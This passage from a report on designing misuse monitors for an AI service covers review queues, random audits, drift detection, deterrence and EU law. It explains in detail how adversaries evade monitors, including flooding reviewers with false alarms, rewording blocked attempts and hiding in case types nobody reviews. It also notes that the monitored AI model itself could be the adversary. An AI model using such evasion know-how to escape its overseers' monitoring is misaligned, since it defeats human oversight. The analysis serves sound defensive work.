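Adaptive Bin Sampling's estimates are less accurate than the bias column suggests. They are right on average, but a single one is typically wrong by 25% to 31%. The second method in the table, which uses a model to estimate the tax on unaudited returns, has a typical error of about 10%, the lowest of the five. This figure combines the method's bias and standard deviation (the square root of 6.1² + 7.5²).

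Henderson and colleagues nevertheless consider estimates like these unacceptable for many public purposes, because nothing guarantees that the bias will stay small. US government guidance from 2018 also required agencies to produce statistically valid estimates of improper payments. A private company has no such duty, but it has a better reason to be careful, because a model that can't recognise the romance scams will estimate that there are none, however many conversations it scores. The company could calculate both figures and investigate if the estimate of harm from the weighted finds is much higher than the model's.

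The tax results also overstate how much a misuse monitor would learn from reviewing cases with high predictions. Almost half of the random tax audits found at least $200, so a program that audits returns with high predictions often gets unexpected results and learns from them. In the invented service, 9,200 random reviews below the cut-off produce only one unexpected result.

### Using a stronger model as the auditor

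The service can draw a far larger sample if software reads it before people do. Suppose a stronger and more expensive model reads 20,000 randomly chosen unreviewed conversations a day and flags 90% of the harmful ones and 0.1% of the harmless ones. People would then read only the 22 or so it flags each day, about two harmful and 20 harmless. In a month they would find about 59 harmful conversations, compared with one every three months when they read 100 randomly chosen conversations a day themselves.

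Each harmful conversation found now represents about 50, so the estimate is 59 × 50 / 30, or 98 missed conversations a day, with a standard error of about 13. The estimate is below 109 because the stronger model overlooks one harmful conversation in ten. This design also protects privacy better, since people open 22 conversations a day instead of 100.

If the service can afford this model, it should first run the model on all 21,900 conversations between 2 and the cut-off. With the same error rates, the model would find about 70 harmful conversations a day and raise 22 false alarms. In practice it would find fewer, because a second model is more likely to miss harmful conversations that the first one missed. This step would improve the ranking, but the service would still need the random sample to measure what lies below 2.

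To find harms that neither model recognises, people should keep reading a few random conversations that the stronger model has passed, and look into users' complaints and police enquiries about conversations that no monitor flagged.

### Detecting drift

A monitor that worked well in January may miss much more by June because users, topics or the AI system have changed. The same combination of cheap and expensive scoring can reveal this, as Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, shows for products whose answers a language model grades for quality. A cheap model grades every answer, and a model that costs eight times as much per call grades a sample. The estimated quality is then

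average cheap grade for all answers + average difference (expensive − cheap) in the sample

If the cheap model's average grade is 0.80 and the expensive model grades the sampled answers 0.06 lower than the cheap one does, the estimate is 0.74. The correction matters most when quality falls in ways the cheap model can't detect.

Li simulated such a case by making the answers on one topic worse, using answers that the expensive model had graded low and the cheap model had graded high. When the decline was mild, a test that pooled all topics never detected it, whether the expensive model graded 10%, 20% or 30% of the answers. A separate test for each topic detected it with samples of the same size. In the paper's main set-up, with 30% sampling, testing by topic detected the local decline in 41 of 60 runs on one dataset and 56 of 60 on another.

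Pooling fails because it dilutes the change. If quality drops by 0.2 in one of six equally large topics, the overall average drops by only 0.03. Li's tests by topic ignore drops of up to 0.05 as possible noise, and a pooled test with the same allowance would ignore the 0.03 drop.

Running more tests raises the chance of a false alarm, so each test needs a higher threshold, which takes somewhat longer to reach. Li's method works like a series of bets against the claim that quality hasn't fallen, starting with a stake of 1. If the claim is true, the chance that the stake ever reaches 300 is at most one in 300. Five measures of quality and six topics make 30 tests, so if each raises an alarm only at 300, the chance of any false alarm is at most 10%. Pooling the topics would leave five tests, which would need a stake of only 50 for the same protection. Because the stake grows by multiplication,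 reaching 300 takes only about one and a half times as long as reaching 50.

This guarantee holds however often staff check the results. It does not hold for the usual practice of repeating an ordinary significance test after every new grade. In Li's experiments, that practice raised false alarms in 75% of runs on one dataset and 67% on the other, although nothing had changed.

Li worked with average quality, which is much easier to measure than a harm that occurs once in thousands of conversations, but testing by topic also helps with rare harms. Suppose there are ten romance scams a day in a language that makes up 1% of the service's traffic, and the stronger model can recognise them. Its daily sample of 20,000 would raise the month's finds from about 59 to 64, which could easily be chance. In that language alone, finds would rise from an expected 0.6 to about 6, and the probability of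 six or more by chance is about one in 25,000. The service can detect such a rise without extra reviews if it counts its finds separately by language, topic and type of customer.

An apparent change may also come from the expensive model, since its supplier can update it without notice. To check for this, Li set aside 200 answers that people had already graded and kept those grades fixed. The expensive model regraded one of these answers after every five new ones. Since these answers stay the same, a shift in the model's grades for them must mean that the model has changed.

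The check detected a real change of model version in all 60 runs on the first dataset and 50 of 60 on the second. A stricter grading instruction was a harder case because it made the product appear to get worse, but the check still attributed the change to the grading model in 110 of 120 runs on the first dataset and all 120 on the second. The check needs enough fixed answers to work. With 50 of them, regraded once per 20 new answers, the system wrongly attributed a simulated change in the grading model to the product in 48 of 60 runs.

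Human reviewers' standards can drift too, for example when a manager tells them to be stricter. A service should therefore give its reviewers and its stronger model the same small set of old conversations every month, using ones whose answers were settled long ago, and check the results before concluding that users have changed.

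## Ranking when the people being watched adapt

Some changes in traffic are responses to the monitor. If people can predict which cases reviewers will read, some people will continue to do harm in cases that reviewers won't read.

Air pollution is a well-documented example. The US Environmental Protection Agency measures the air at some sites only every third, sixth or twelfth day, and it has published the schedule on its website. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data to study the six-day schedule and found significantly worse air on unmonitored days. The difference came from short-term cuts in pollution on monitored days, especially when a city was at risk of breaking the limits. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days.

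The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) estimated that fine-particle pollution rose by about 9% on average when some monitoring sites that run every third day were offline. It didn't show cheating at any particular site. But among the sites with worse air on offline days, 18% would have failed the air quality standards instead of meeting them if those days had counted. The inspectors advised the EPA to restrict who sees the schedule and to check sites against other measurements, and the agency agreed. But a schedule that repeats every three days is easy to work out, so choosing the days at random would probably be safer.

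A ranked queue can be just as predictable. An adversary (anyone who changes tactics to get past the monitor) only needs to know that reviewers never reach a certain kind of case, not the exact cut-off.

### How much review deters a violation

Suppose a violation gains a user g if nobody reviews it and costs the user F if someone does. If the probability of review is q, the user's expected gain is (1 − q)g − qF. The violation stops being worthwhile when

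q ≥ g / (g + F)

With g = 1 and F = 9, the service has to review 10% of such violations. A user who continued until caught would get away with nine violations on average, and the loss of 9 when caught would cancel the gain of 9.

The formula assumes that a user gains nothing from a violation that is reviewed. If the user has already read the reply, they keep the gain, and the required review probability rises to g/F, or 11%. If reviewers overlook 16% of the violations they review, the required probability is about 12% instead of 10%. Making violations take more effort lowers it, and if the effort of each attempt offsets 0.5 of the gain, 5% is enough.

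If the invented service picked its 1,000 reviews at random, each conversation would have a 0.1% chance of review, which would deter only users who stand to lose at least 999 times what they gain. With a ranking, the average harmful conversation has a 45% chance of review, which is enough to deter users who stand to lose more than about 1.2 times what they gain.

But individual cases differ widely from the average. The romance scams that the monitor scores like harmless conversations each have only a 0.09% chance of review, so deterring them would take a penalty about 1,100 times the gain. If a monitor always gives some type of harm a very low score, the chance of review is zero and no penalty is large enough. Ranking therefore deters the harms that the monitor detects and gives adversaries a reason to switch to the others.

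Reviewing some low-scoring cases at random closes this gap only if the penalty is large or the neglected area is small. Suppose 5,000 conversations a day are in the neglected language. If users who are caught would lose 9 times what they stood to gain, deterring them would take a 10% chance of review, or 500 reviews a day, which is half the audit budget. If they would lose 99 times their gain, a 1% chance would be enough, and that would take only 50 reviews a day.

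### Where deterrence fails

The loss F is small if a banned user can simply open another account, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker did. If F equals the user's gain from one violation, the service has to review half of all violations to deter them. If F is a tenth of that gain, the service has to review 91%. Requiring a phone number or a payment raises F but burdens harmless users who prefer to stay anonymous.

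Deterrence also fails with people who act on impulse or don't know that anyone reviews conversations. Reviewers can still stop such people after finding them, but the service has to find them all, because none will hold back out of caution. The same is true if the adversary is the monitored AI model itself, since a penalty might not matter to it.

More enforcement can make evasion easier. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) reports a randomised trial in Chile's street markets, where selling hake is illegal every September while the fish reproduce. Inspectors visited some markets on a predictable schedule and others unpredictably, and they visited some more often than others. Undercover shoppers then tried to buy hake.

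Predictable visits became less effective as vendors moved their sales to other days and markets. Frequent visits also worked less well than occasional ones. Vendors who saw more inspections learned faster how inspectors worked, and many hid the hake but still sold it to customers who asked.

Users of an AI service learn less from each review because they don't see the reviewer at work. But they notice bans, and if a ban follows within minutes of a request, they can easily guess what caused it. Closing several accounts together some days later reveals less but lets the harm continue in the meantime, so it suits slow harms such as spam better than urgent ones.

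### Choosing the order at random

Reviewers can use game theory to choose an order that still works when adversaries know about it. *Get Your Workload in Order* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2018) studies hospital staff who look at patients' records without a good reason. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center, software raises more than 30,000 alerts on a typical workday, far more than the privacy officers can check.

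In this model, the auditor sets a maximum number of audits for each type of alert and a probability for each order of going through the types. Potential violators know these limits and probabilities, but not which order the auditor will draw that day. Each chooses the violation with the highest expected gain, and the auditor tries to make that gain as small as possible.

In a small test case, an average of about 19 alerts arrive per round, and the auditor has time for only six audits. The best policy audits at most two alerts of each type and randomly picks one of four orders for checking the types, each with a different type last. The auditor usually runs out of audits before reaching the last type.

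| Alert type | Average number of alerts | Violator's gain if not audited | Chance that the type comes last | Approximate chance of audit for one alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3.4 | 16% | 28% |
| 2 | 5 | 3.7 | 23% | 31% |
| 3 | 4 | 4.0 | 33% | 34% |
| 4 | 4 | 4.3 | 27% | 36% |

The chance of an audit rises with the gain, so all four violations are about equally attractive and a violator can't do better by switching to another type. After subtracting the penalty of 4 for getting caught and the 0.4 deducted for trying, each is worth about 0.9 to the violator. Six audits are therefore too few to deter anyone. With eight, the average violator would lose slightly.

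Yan and colleagues also tested the method on 28 workdays of real access logs from Vanderbilt, using seven alert types that together produced about 420 alerts a day. With enough time for 90 audits a day, the method's policy deterred every potential violator. Auditing the most harmful type first, as many organisations would by instinct, was one of the worst policies tested because violators could predict which types the auditor wouldn't reach.

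Yan and colleagues used real logs but hypothetical violators. They also assigned the gains and penalties themselves, so 90 audits out of 420 alerts isn't a target for other organisations. Their model assumes that violators are fully rational, that the auditor knows who they might be, and that each violation happens in one step.

### A policy that responds to the day's alerts

The best use of reviewers' time also depends on which alerts have arrived. In *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019), Tong, Laszka and colleagues trained a policy that divides the audit budget among alert types based on the number of unreviewed alerts of each type. The reviewers then pick alerts at random within each type.

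The attacker in this model sees every alert, knows which ones the defender has already reviewed, and knows the probabilities in the defender's policy. It doesn't know which alerts the defender will review next. Its main limit is a budget of time or effort. In the main intrusion test, that budget was 120 minutes, enough for one password-guessing attack or two quicker attacks.

Training alternates between the two sides. One program learns the best attack on the current defence, another learns the best defence against the current attacks, and both results join a collection of strategies. After each round, the software calculates how often each side should use each strategy. Training stops when neither side can improve noticeably, which took fewer than 15 rounds.

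Tong and colleagues tested this on alerts from Suricata, a program that detects network intrusions. Ordinary traffic produced about 92,000 false alerts every half hour, and in one setting the defender could review 1,000 alerts. Suricata assigns each alert a priority level, but the two top-priority types in the test produced about 48,000 false alerts, so a defender who followed the levels would never reach the lower-priority alerts. Four of the seven attacks raised no top-priority alerts. Password guessing, for example, raised 1,230 alerts of a second-priority type that had about 7,200 false ones. Reviewing ten random alerts of that type would have caught the attack 79% of the time.

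The learned policy did 50% better than dividing the audits evenly among alert types, and dividing them evenly did much better than following Suricata's priorities. When the defender misjudged the attacker's budget, the result was only about 5% worse.

In a second test, on credit card fraud, the learned policy typically did at least 25% better than the alternatives. One alternative, the method of Yan and colleagues, sometimes did worse than an even split because it plans for a single period while attackers adapt over several. But Yan and colleagues' method beat the learned policy by 8% to 13% against a simple attacker who always chose the most damaging fraud, so preparing for the cleverest possible adversary can make a defence slightly worse against ordinary ones.

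*SAC-AP* (Chavali, Gupta and Saxena, 2022) used a different learning algorithm in the same game and reduced the defender's loss by up to another 30%. The attackers in both studies were also trained with machine learning, so a real attacker might find weaknesses they missed.

There is little evidence from real operations to settle this. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 87 studies and found that only nine used real alert data or a working deployment. Hardly any studies of alert prioritisation tested their methods against adversaries who adapt.

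An AI company could probably get much of the benefit without a trained policy. Each day, it could divide part of its audit budget at random among types of case, with a higher chance for types where violators have more to gain. It should also reserve a few reviews for types with little ordinary traffic, where fewer ordinary cases would obscure a violation.

### When false alarms fill the list

Adversaries can also hide by flooding reviewers with false alarms. If 500 harmless conversations a day score higher than everything else, they take half of the hypothetical service's 1,000 review places, and the number of real cases reviewers find falls from 91 to about 74. If false alarms take 900 places, reviewers find about 40. The first 500 do fairly little damage because they displace the least suspicious cases on the list, but later ones do more because they displace more suspicious cases. With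 1,000 false alarms, reviewers would find no real cases. That is only 0.1% of the service's traffic, and one person with a script could produce it.

False alarms can also fill the queue by accident. A customer might run the same safety test thousands of times, or a supposed trick for getting around the safeguards might spread on social media and prompt thousands of curious people to try it. This affects the queue in the same way as a deliberate flood, so the service needs defences even if it doesn't expect an attack.

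A flood is easy to spot if someone is looking for it, because the cut-off rises, as in any surge, and reviewers keep reading the same thing. Automatic blocking is much less vulnerable because it has no audit budget to use up. Holds are more vulnerable than a queue because a flood also delays harmless users waiting for an answer.

### Grouping and caps

Network security teams have faced deliberate floods of false alarms for decades. In 2001 the FBI warned of a program that sent harmless data designed to trigger intrusion alarms. *Strategic Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems* (Tedesco and Aickelin, 2008) describes a defence that limits how fast each kind of alert can reach the analyst. Every alert needs a token to pass, and new tokens arrive at a fixed rate. Unused tokens accumulate up to a maximum, so a short burst of real alerts still gets through. The software also reports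 how many alerts it withholds.

A limit of two alerts a second, with bursts of up to 20, reduced a recorded flood from 300,741 alerts to 696. The test measured only alert volume and computing time, not whether an analyst would still have seen a real attack.

Tedesco and Aickelin warn that simple limits on the number of alerts can discard important ones and even help an attacker hide. They therefore use a map of how one step of an intrusion leads to the next, and set a separate limit for each step. An attacker who floods one step with alerts then can't use up the places reserved for another.

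The invented service could group near-identical conversations and give each group one place on the list. If the 500 worthless conversations all came from one template, they would take a single place, and reviewers would again find about 91 harmful conversations. Reviewers should see how many conversations each group contains and how they differ, since an adversary could hide a real request among the copies. Grouping works less well if the adversary rewrites each message, which is easy to do with a language model.

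A cap on places per account doesn't depend on how the conversations are worded. If the 500 conversations come from 20 accounts and each account can have at most five places, the flood takes 100 places and reviewers make about three fewer finds a day. To take all 500 places, the adversary would need 100 accounts, which is another reason to make new accounts harder to obtain. The cap should apply only to the main list, so that a reviewer who opens an account's case can still see its other conversations.

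Caps on the number of cases reviewed for each type of harm need more care. Suppose reviewers read at most 50 cases of one type a day, which is normally enough to cover them all. If an adversary adds 450 false alarms of that type and reviewers choose at random, the chance that they read any particular case falls to 10%. That is just enough to deter a user with g = 1 and F = 9. If reviewers instead took the 50 highest scores, the adversary could make the false alarms score higher than the real violation, so that nobody read it.

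Reserving some review slots for randomly chosen cases limits the damage from both flooding and evasion. A flood of 1,000 conversations that fills the ranked list barely changes a random draw from a million. The random audits used to measure missed harm also do this, although they are usually too small to deter anyone by themselves.

### What to keep secret

A service should keep its cut-off and exact ranking rules private. Users would struggle to discover the cut-off anyway, because they never see their scores. But secrecy is a poor main defence, because former employees know the rules, adversaries can compare which of their accounts stay open, and the Chilean vendors learned how inspectors worked by watching them.

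The games of Yan and colleagues and of Tong and colleagues suggest a better standard, because in both the adversary already knows the policy. A designer can ask what an adversary would do if the rules leaked. If the adversary could hide in an obvious type of case that nobody ever reviews, the service should fix that first.

The service should tell users that people review some conversations and what the penalties are, because reviews can't deter users who don't know about them. It can do this without explaining which cases get reviewed first.

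### What an adversary learns from a block

A fixed blocking threshold gives an adversary immediate feedback. Each attempt either works or fails, and the adversary can reword a failed attempt and try again. If a monitor blocks 95% of harmful attempts and each rewording is an independent try, the adversary has a 90% chance of getting through at least once in 45 attempts (1 − 0.95^45).

But the failed attempts are also evidence. If the service suspends an account after three blocks, the adversary has only a 14% chance of success per account and needs 15 accounts to reach 90%. If the monitor blocks 0.1% of harmless conversations, a harmless user with 20 conversations has only about a one in 900,000 chance of three blocks. This again assumes independent errors, but a security researcher might be blocked three times in an afternoon, so a person should review the account before the suspension becomes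 permanent.

With delayed review, the adversary can't tell which attempts looked suspicious. Every attempt succeeds at first, and if a ban follows days later, any of the recent conversations could have caused it. That makes the monitor's boundary much harder to map. But delayed review doesn't stop an adversary who needs only one answer, because they get it before the review happens and have no reason to map the boundary.

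A warning falls between the two. *To Warn or Not to Warn* (2019) models an auditor who decides as each alert arrives whether to warn the user, then reviews a limited number of alerts at the end of the day. Warnings can help a small number of reviews deter more users. Suppose there are 1,000 suspicious requests a day and time to review 50. If reviewers choose at random, each request has a 5% chance of review, which is too low to deter a user with g = 1 and F = 9. If the service instead warns a random half of the users before it answers, and reviews only requests from that half, a warned user faces a 10% chance of review and has no reason to continue.

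The other half can go ahead safely, and a well-informed adversary will know that no warning means no review. Even so, the service deters half of these violations instead of none, with the same number of reviews. It must still review the adversaries it warned after most of them have given up, or the warnings will soon stop working.

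## Unequal burdens, and when the law treats a score as a decision

Most people whose conversations reach a reviewer aren't adversaries, and many harmful conversations never reach one. Both kinds of error can fall mainly on certain groups, and some of the people affected have a legal right to challenge the outcome.

### Who bears each error

When a monitor wrongly flags a harmless case, a reviewer reads it. On a chat service, the user loses some privacy. In a tax or welfare office, the same error can lead to demands for documents and a delayed payment. When a monitor misses a harmful case, no one reads it, and the burden falls on the victim, who may never have used the service and may never learn that a monitor scored the conversation.

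A small difference in scores between groups produces a large difference in how often they are reviewed. Suppose one group of users makes up 5% of traffic, and their harmless conversations score half a point higher than other people's, perhaps because they write about medicine or computer security. The cut-off rises to 3.17, and this group accounts for about 190 of the 914 harmless conversations that reviewers read each day. Reviewers are five times as likely to read a harmless conversation from this group as one from anyone else. The gap is wider when reviewers can read less of the traffic. If they could read 10% of it, they would be only about 2.2 times as likely to read a harmless conversation from this group.

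Misses can be just as uneven, as with the lower recall of OpenAI's image classifier for children tagged as Black. A group can also suffer both false alarms and misses, for example if a monitor mistakes the group's slang for threats and overlooks real threats in the group's language.

### Race and tax audits in the United States

The best evidence on wrongful flags comes from the IRS. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) studied about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and 780,000 ordinary audits. They also used nearly 72,000 random audits, which avoid selective labels.

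The IRS doesn't record race, so the researchers estimated the probability b that each taxpayer is Black from the person's first name, surname and neighbourhood. They then calculated audit rates in two ways. In the first, a taxpayer with a 70% chance of being Black counts as 0.7 of a Black taxpayer and 0.3 of a non-Black one:

audit rate for Black taxpayers = Σ bY / Σ b

where Y is 1 if the IRS audited the return and 0 if it didn't. This method understates the gap if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than non-Black taxpayers with the same b. The other method fits a straight line to the audit rates and compares its values at b = 0 and b = 1. It overstates the gap if people with a higher b face more audits even within the same race, for example because they are poorer. Voter records from North Carolina, which include race, suggested that both conditions hold, so the true gap should lie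 between the two estimates.

By these estimates, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of non-Black taxpayers, although its selection process doesn't use race. Most of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), the benefit for low-paid workers. To find the cause, Elzayn and colleagues simulated other ways of choosing the same number of claimants to audit. The table uses the lower estimate.

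| Returns chosen for audit | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, non-Black claimants |
|---|---|---|
| The IRS's actual choice | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest actual overclaims of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted underpayment of any kind | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest actual underpayment of any kind | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The gap reverses when the ranking counts all unpaid tax instead of only overclaimed credits. The IRS's main programme for auditing EITC claimants looks for overclaimed credits. These often involve a child who doesn't qualify, an error that is more common among Black claimants. Family structure probably explains part of the difference, because the rules don't let people claim an unmarried partner's child. The largest underpayments come from claimants who hide business income, who are disproportionately non-Black.

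In the simulations, the choice between targeting total underpayment and targeting overclaimed credits mattered far more than the choice between ranking by expected dollars and ranking by the probability of an error. The ranking method had no consistent effect. Compared with ranking by the probability of an error above $100, ranking by dollars selected relatively fewer Black claimants when the target was total underpayment and relatively more when it was overclaimed credits. Choosing which money to count is a policy decision, like setting the severity weights in a misuse queue.

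The IRS has a practical reason for its choice. Auditing an EITC return with substantial business income costs about $370, compared with $23 for other EITC returns. Ranking by predicted total underpayment would raise the share of these expensive audits from 3% to 93%, and the average cost from about $33 to $345. With a fixed staff, the IRS would also have to audit fewer claimants. But the average audit would find $10,164 in underpayment instead of $5,952, and that increase is far larger than the extra cost, even if the IRS can't collect all of it.

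Prediction errors widen the gap. A perfect ranking by overclaimed credits would produce a gap of 1.08 percentage points, and the simulated model produced one of 1.75. One reason may be that the birth records the IRS uses to check family relationships lack the father's details for 54% of returns from Black claimants and 37% of those from other claimants, which makes it harder to confirm a father who qualifies. When the researchers removed six of the model's inputs that were strongly related to race, the gap shrank and the model found about as much money. They couldn't test this on the IRS's own formula and publish the details, because the formula is confidential.

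### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam tried to prevent such a gap before it used its model. From 2019 the city developed Smart Check, which scored applications for welfare benefits and picked out those an investigator should examine. An investigator can demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home, and payments may stop in the meantime. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong.

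Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by a group of investigative journalists, describes a model with 15 inputs, none of which was gender, nationality or ethnic background. Every application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, so this was a fixed threshold and not a ranked list. The first version gave these results:

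| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of blameless applicants flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants in the first three rows and against Dutch applicants in the last. The measures conflict because investigators judged about 60% of the non-Dutch applications in this data to be worth investigating, compared with 47% of the Dutch ones. If b is that base rate and w the share of flags that are wrong, then for any group

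false-positive rate = b/(1 − b) × w/(1 − w) × recall

If Amsterdam had given both groups the same w and the same recall, the false-positive rate for non-Dutch applicants would still have been about 1.67 times as high. No adjustment can make all these measures equal while the base rates differ, unless the model is perfect. The base rates may also be biased, because they come from human investigators' judgements.

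The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it chose to equalise the share of Western and non-Western applicants who were wrongly flagged. It retrained the model on the same past cases with new weights. Among non-Western applicants, cases that had deserved investigation counted for less and harmless cases counted for more. The weights for Western applicants changed in the opposite direction. On the earlier test data, this removed most of the gap between the two groups.

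When Amsterdam used the model on real applicants in 2023, the gap appeared again, but this time the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men. The model sent more people to investigators than the old process did, but the share of cases worth investigating hardly improved. Lighthouse Reports suggests the threshold was too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A ranked list of fixed length would have prevented the extra investigations, but it wouldn't have removed the bias.

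The city's own research site, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favourable account. It reports that the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer wrong flags, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. In both accounts, nobody could rule out discrimination. The alderman responsible stopped the project for that reason in November 2023, and the city council agreed the following April.

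Opponents had also argued that even a fair model wasn't worth using. In 2022 a council of benefit recipients and their advocates called the project disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, an outside adviser, said the city hadn't shown enough benefit to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. Amnesty International wants to ban all government use of risk-profiling algorithms (van Trigt, 2026, *Amnesty International*).

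Stopping the model didn't make the process fair, though. When the city tested its human caseworkers, they wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often than others. The caseworkers couldn't have met the standard that ended the project either. A better comparison would run both methods on the same applications and check a random sample of those that neither flagged.

### Whether a ranking is only advice

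*Researchworthiness*, Amsterdam's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, states that the model "only advises". One employee checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, another investigated it, and a third decided on the benefit. "Only advises" is a fair description of the model's role in deciding who received money, but it is less accurate about the model's role in deciding who was investigated. The score largely determined which applicants faced an investigation, which is a burden in itself.

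US tax audits involve even less human judgement at the start. A programme that selects returns without a person looking at them picked about three quarters of the audited EITC returns. The IRS usually withholds the refund until the audit is over, so selection burdens taxpayers before any official makes a final decision. People who don't reply normally lose the money they claimed.

The people who handle a case after it is flagged can also add bias. In October 2026, Dutch media reported on an internal analysis at the UWV, the national benefits agency. It found that the agency's fraud unit fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames*).

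A score can also be put to a new use. The Dutch office that pays childcare benefits uses an algorithm to find parents who may need help to avoid large repayments, and more than 1,800 parents had accepted that help by June 2024. But the country's Court of Audit warned in 2025 that staff who look for fraud could read the advisers' notes. A parent who accepts help may therefore be giving evidence to an investigator. Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026) reports that the office still uses the algorithm and hasn't registered it, so parents can't check how it works.

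To test whether a score is only advice, a service should check what happens when the score is wrong. A high rate of agreement proves little, since reviewers should agree with a good monitor. In the invented service, reviewers dismiss about 924 of the 1,000 conversations they read, so the score doesn't decide who gets banned. If they saw only conversations that scored above 5, they could approve every ban without reading anything and still be right 94% of the time. Adding harmless test cases with deliberately high scores would reveal whether reviewers were doing this. The service should run the same test for each outcome, because a score may barely influence bans but almost entirely determine whose conversations a stranger reads.

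### The SCHUFA judgment

A score's actual influence also matters under European law. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. In the leading case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency.

A lender had refused someone credit because of a SCHUFA score. The applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score and delete the data behind it. SCHUFA explained the score only in general terms and said that its customers, not SCHUFA, decided whether to lend. Verfassungsblog (2023) lists Article 22's three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must significantly affect the person. Nobody doubted that software had produced the score, so the main question was whether a score counts as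 a decision.

The court held that a credit score counts as a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders refused a loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low. The judges also wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have to ask the lender for an explanation, and the lender usually doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores.

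Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, a law firm's commentary, notes that the Court of Justice treated Article 22 as a general prohibition, which applies even if nobody invokes it. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person has explicitly agreed to. When a contract or consent justifies the decision, the person can still give their own view, contest the result and demand that a human look at the case. The court sent the case back to the German court to decide whether a German law on credit scoring qualified as an exception.

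The ruling concerns credit scores, so applying it to misuse monitors is an inference. A single blocked reply probably isn't significant enough for Article 22 to apply. An automatic ban might be, especially if the user runs a business through the account. A company that sells suspicion scores could itself be making automated decisions if its customers ban nearly everyone with a high score. A queue with genuine human review should fall outside Article 22, but one in which reviewers approve whatever the monitor suggests may not.

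The hardest case is when a platform's software ranks a victim's report so low that nobody reads it. The score has then decided the outcome without human involvement. The victim could argue that this affects them as seriously as a refused loan, but the SCHUFA judgment doesn't settle the point.

### EU rules for platforms and high-risk systems

The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online services in the EU and has applied in full since February 2024. Its duties depend on the type of service. Hosting services, which store information for their users, must give reasons for restrictions and handle reports of illegal content. Online platforms, which store information and spread it to the public, must also offer a complaints process and prioritise reports from "trusted flaggers", expert organisations that a national regulator has approved. Small companies are exempt from most of the extra duties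 for platforms.

The AI Act, a separate EU law, requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems in its Article 14. These rules and the DSA affect the two designs differently:

| Rule | Automatic block or ban | Ranked queue |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons (DSA, Article 17) | The service must explain the restriction when it takes effect | No duty until a reviewer restricts something, but the explanation must mention that software found the case |
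| Complaints (DSA, Article 20) | Software can't decide the complaint alone | People can also complain if the platform rejects their report |
| Trusted flaggers (DSA, Article 22) | No direct effect on the threshold | Their reports must get priority |
| Human oversight (AI Act, Article 14) | Someone must be able to override or stop the system | Reviewers must understand its limits and be able to disregard its scores |

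Article 16 of the DSA requires a hosting service to decide on every valid report of illegal content in a timely and careful way. A platform therefore can't let these reports expire unread, as it might with low-scoring conversations in a misuse queue. The reports belong with appeals, in a list that reviewers must finish. Hiding or demoting a post while it waits for review is also a restriction, so the platform may have to explain it even if nobody has reached a decision.

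Giving trusted flaggers' reports priority leaves less room to review other cases, but it may be worth it. If trusted flaggers sent 200 reports a day to the invented service's reviewers, the main list would shrink to 800 conversations and lose about six of its 91 finds. The reports would make up for that loss if at least one in 30 was correct. The law doesn't stop a platform from ranking these reports against each other by severity.

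The DSA's rules on complaints and trusted flaggers generally don't apply to private conversations with a chatbot, because those conversations don't reach the public. The rules could apply to features that let users publish chats or share their own bots. A company that stores a user's chat history might count as a hosting service, but this is unsettled, particularly for text that the model wrote. If it does, Article 18 requires it to tell the police promptly when it suspects a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. This duty extends to crimes that are likely to happen, even if the danger isn't imminent, so it is broader than the rule OpenAI applied to the Tumbler Ridge attacker in 2025. The GDPR, by contrast, clearly covers chatbots that process the personal data of people in the EU.

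The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes deciding who is eligible for public benefits, scoring people's credit and triaging emergency patients. It doesn't mention monitoring chatbots for misuse, but it could cover an employer that uses a monitor to evaluate its staff's behaviour. The Act exempts some systems that only prepare a human decision, but never those that profile people, so calling a score "advice" wouldn't exempt a system that ranks individuals by their behaviour.

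The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until as late as December 2027 for the uses listed here. An organisation with such a system should confirm the current date before treating Article 14 as binding or optional. The article is a useful standard either way, but effective oversight of a ranking must also include a random audit.

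### Records that let people contest the outcome

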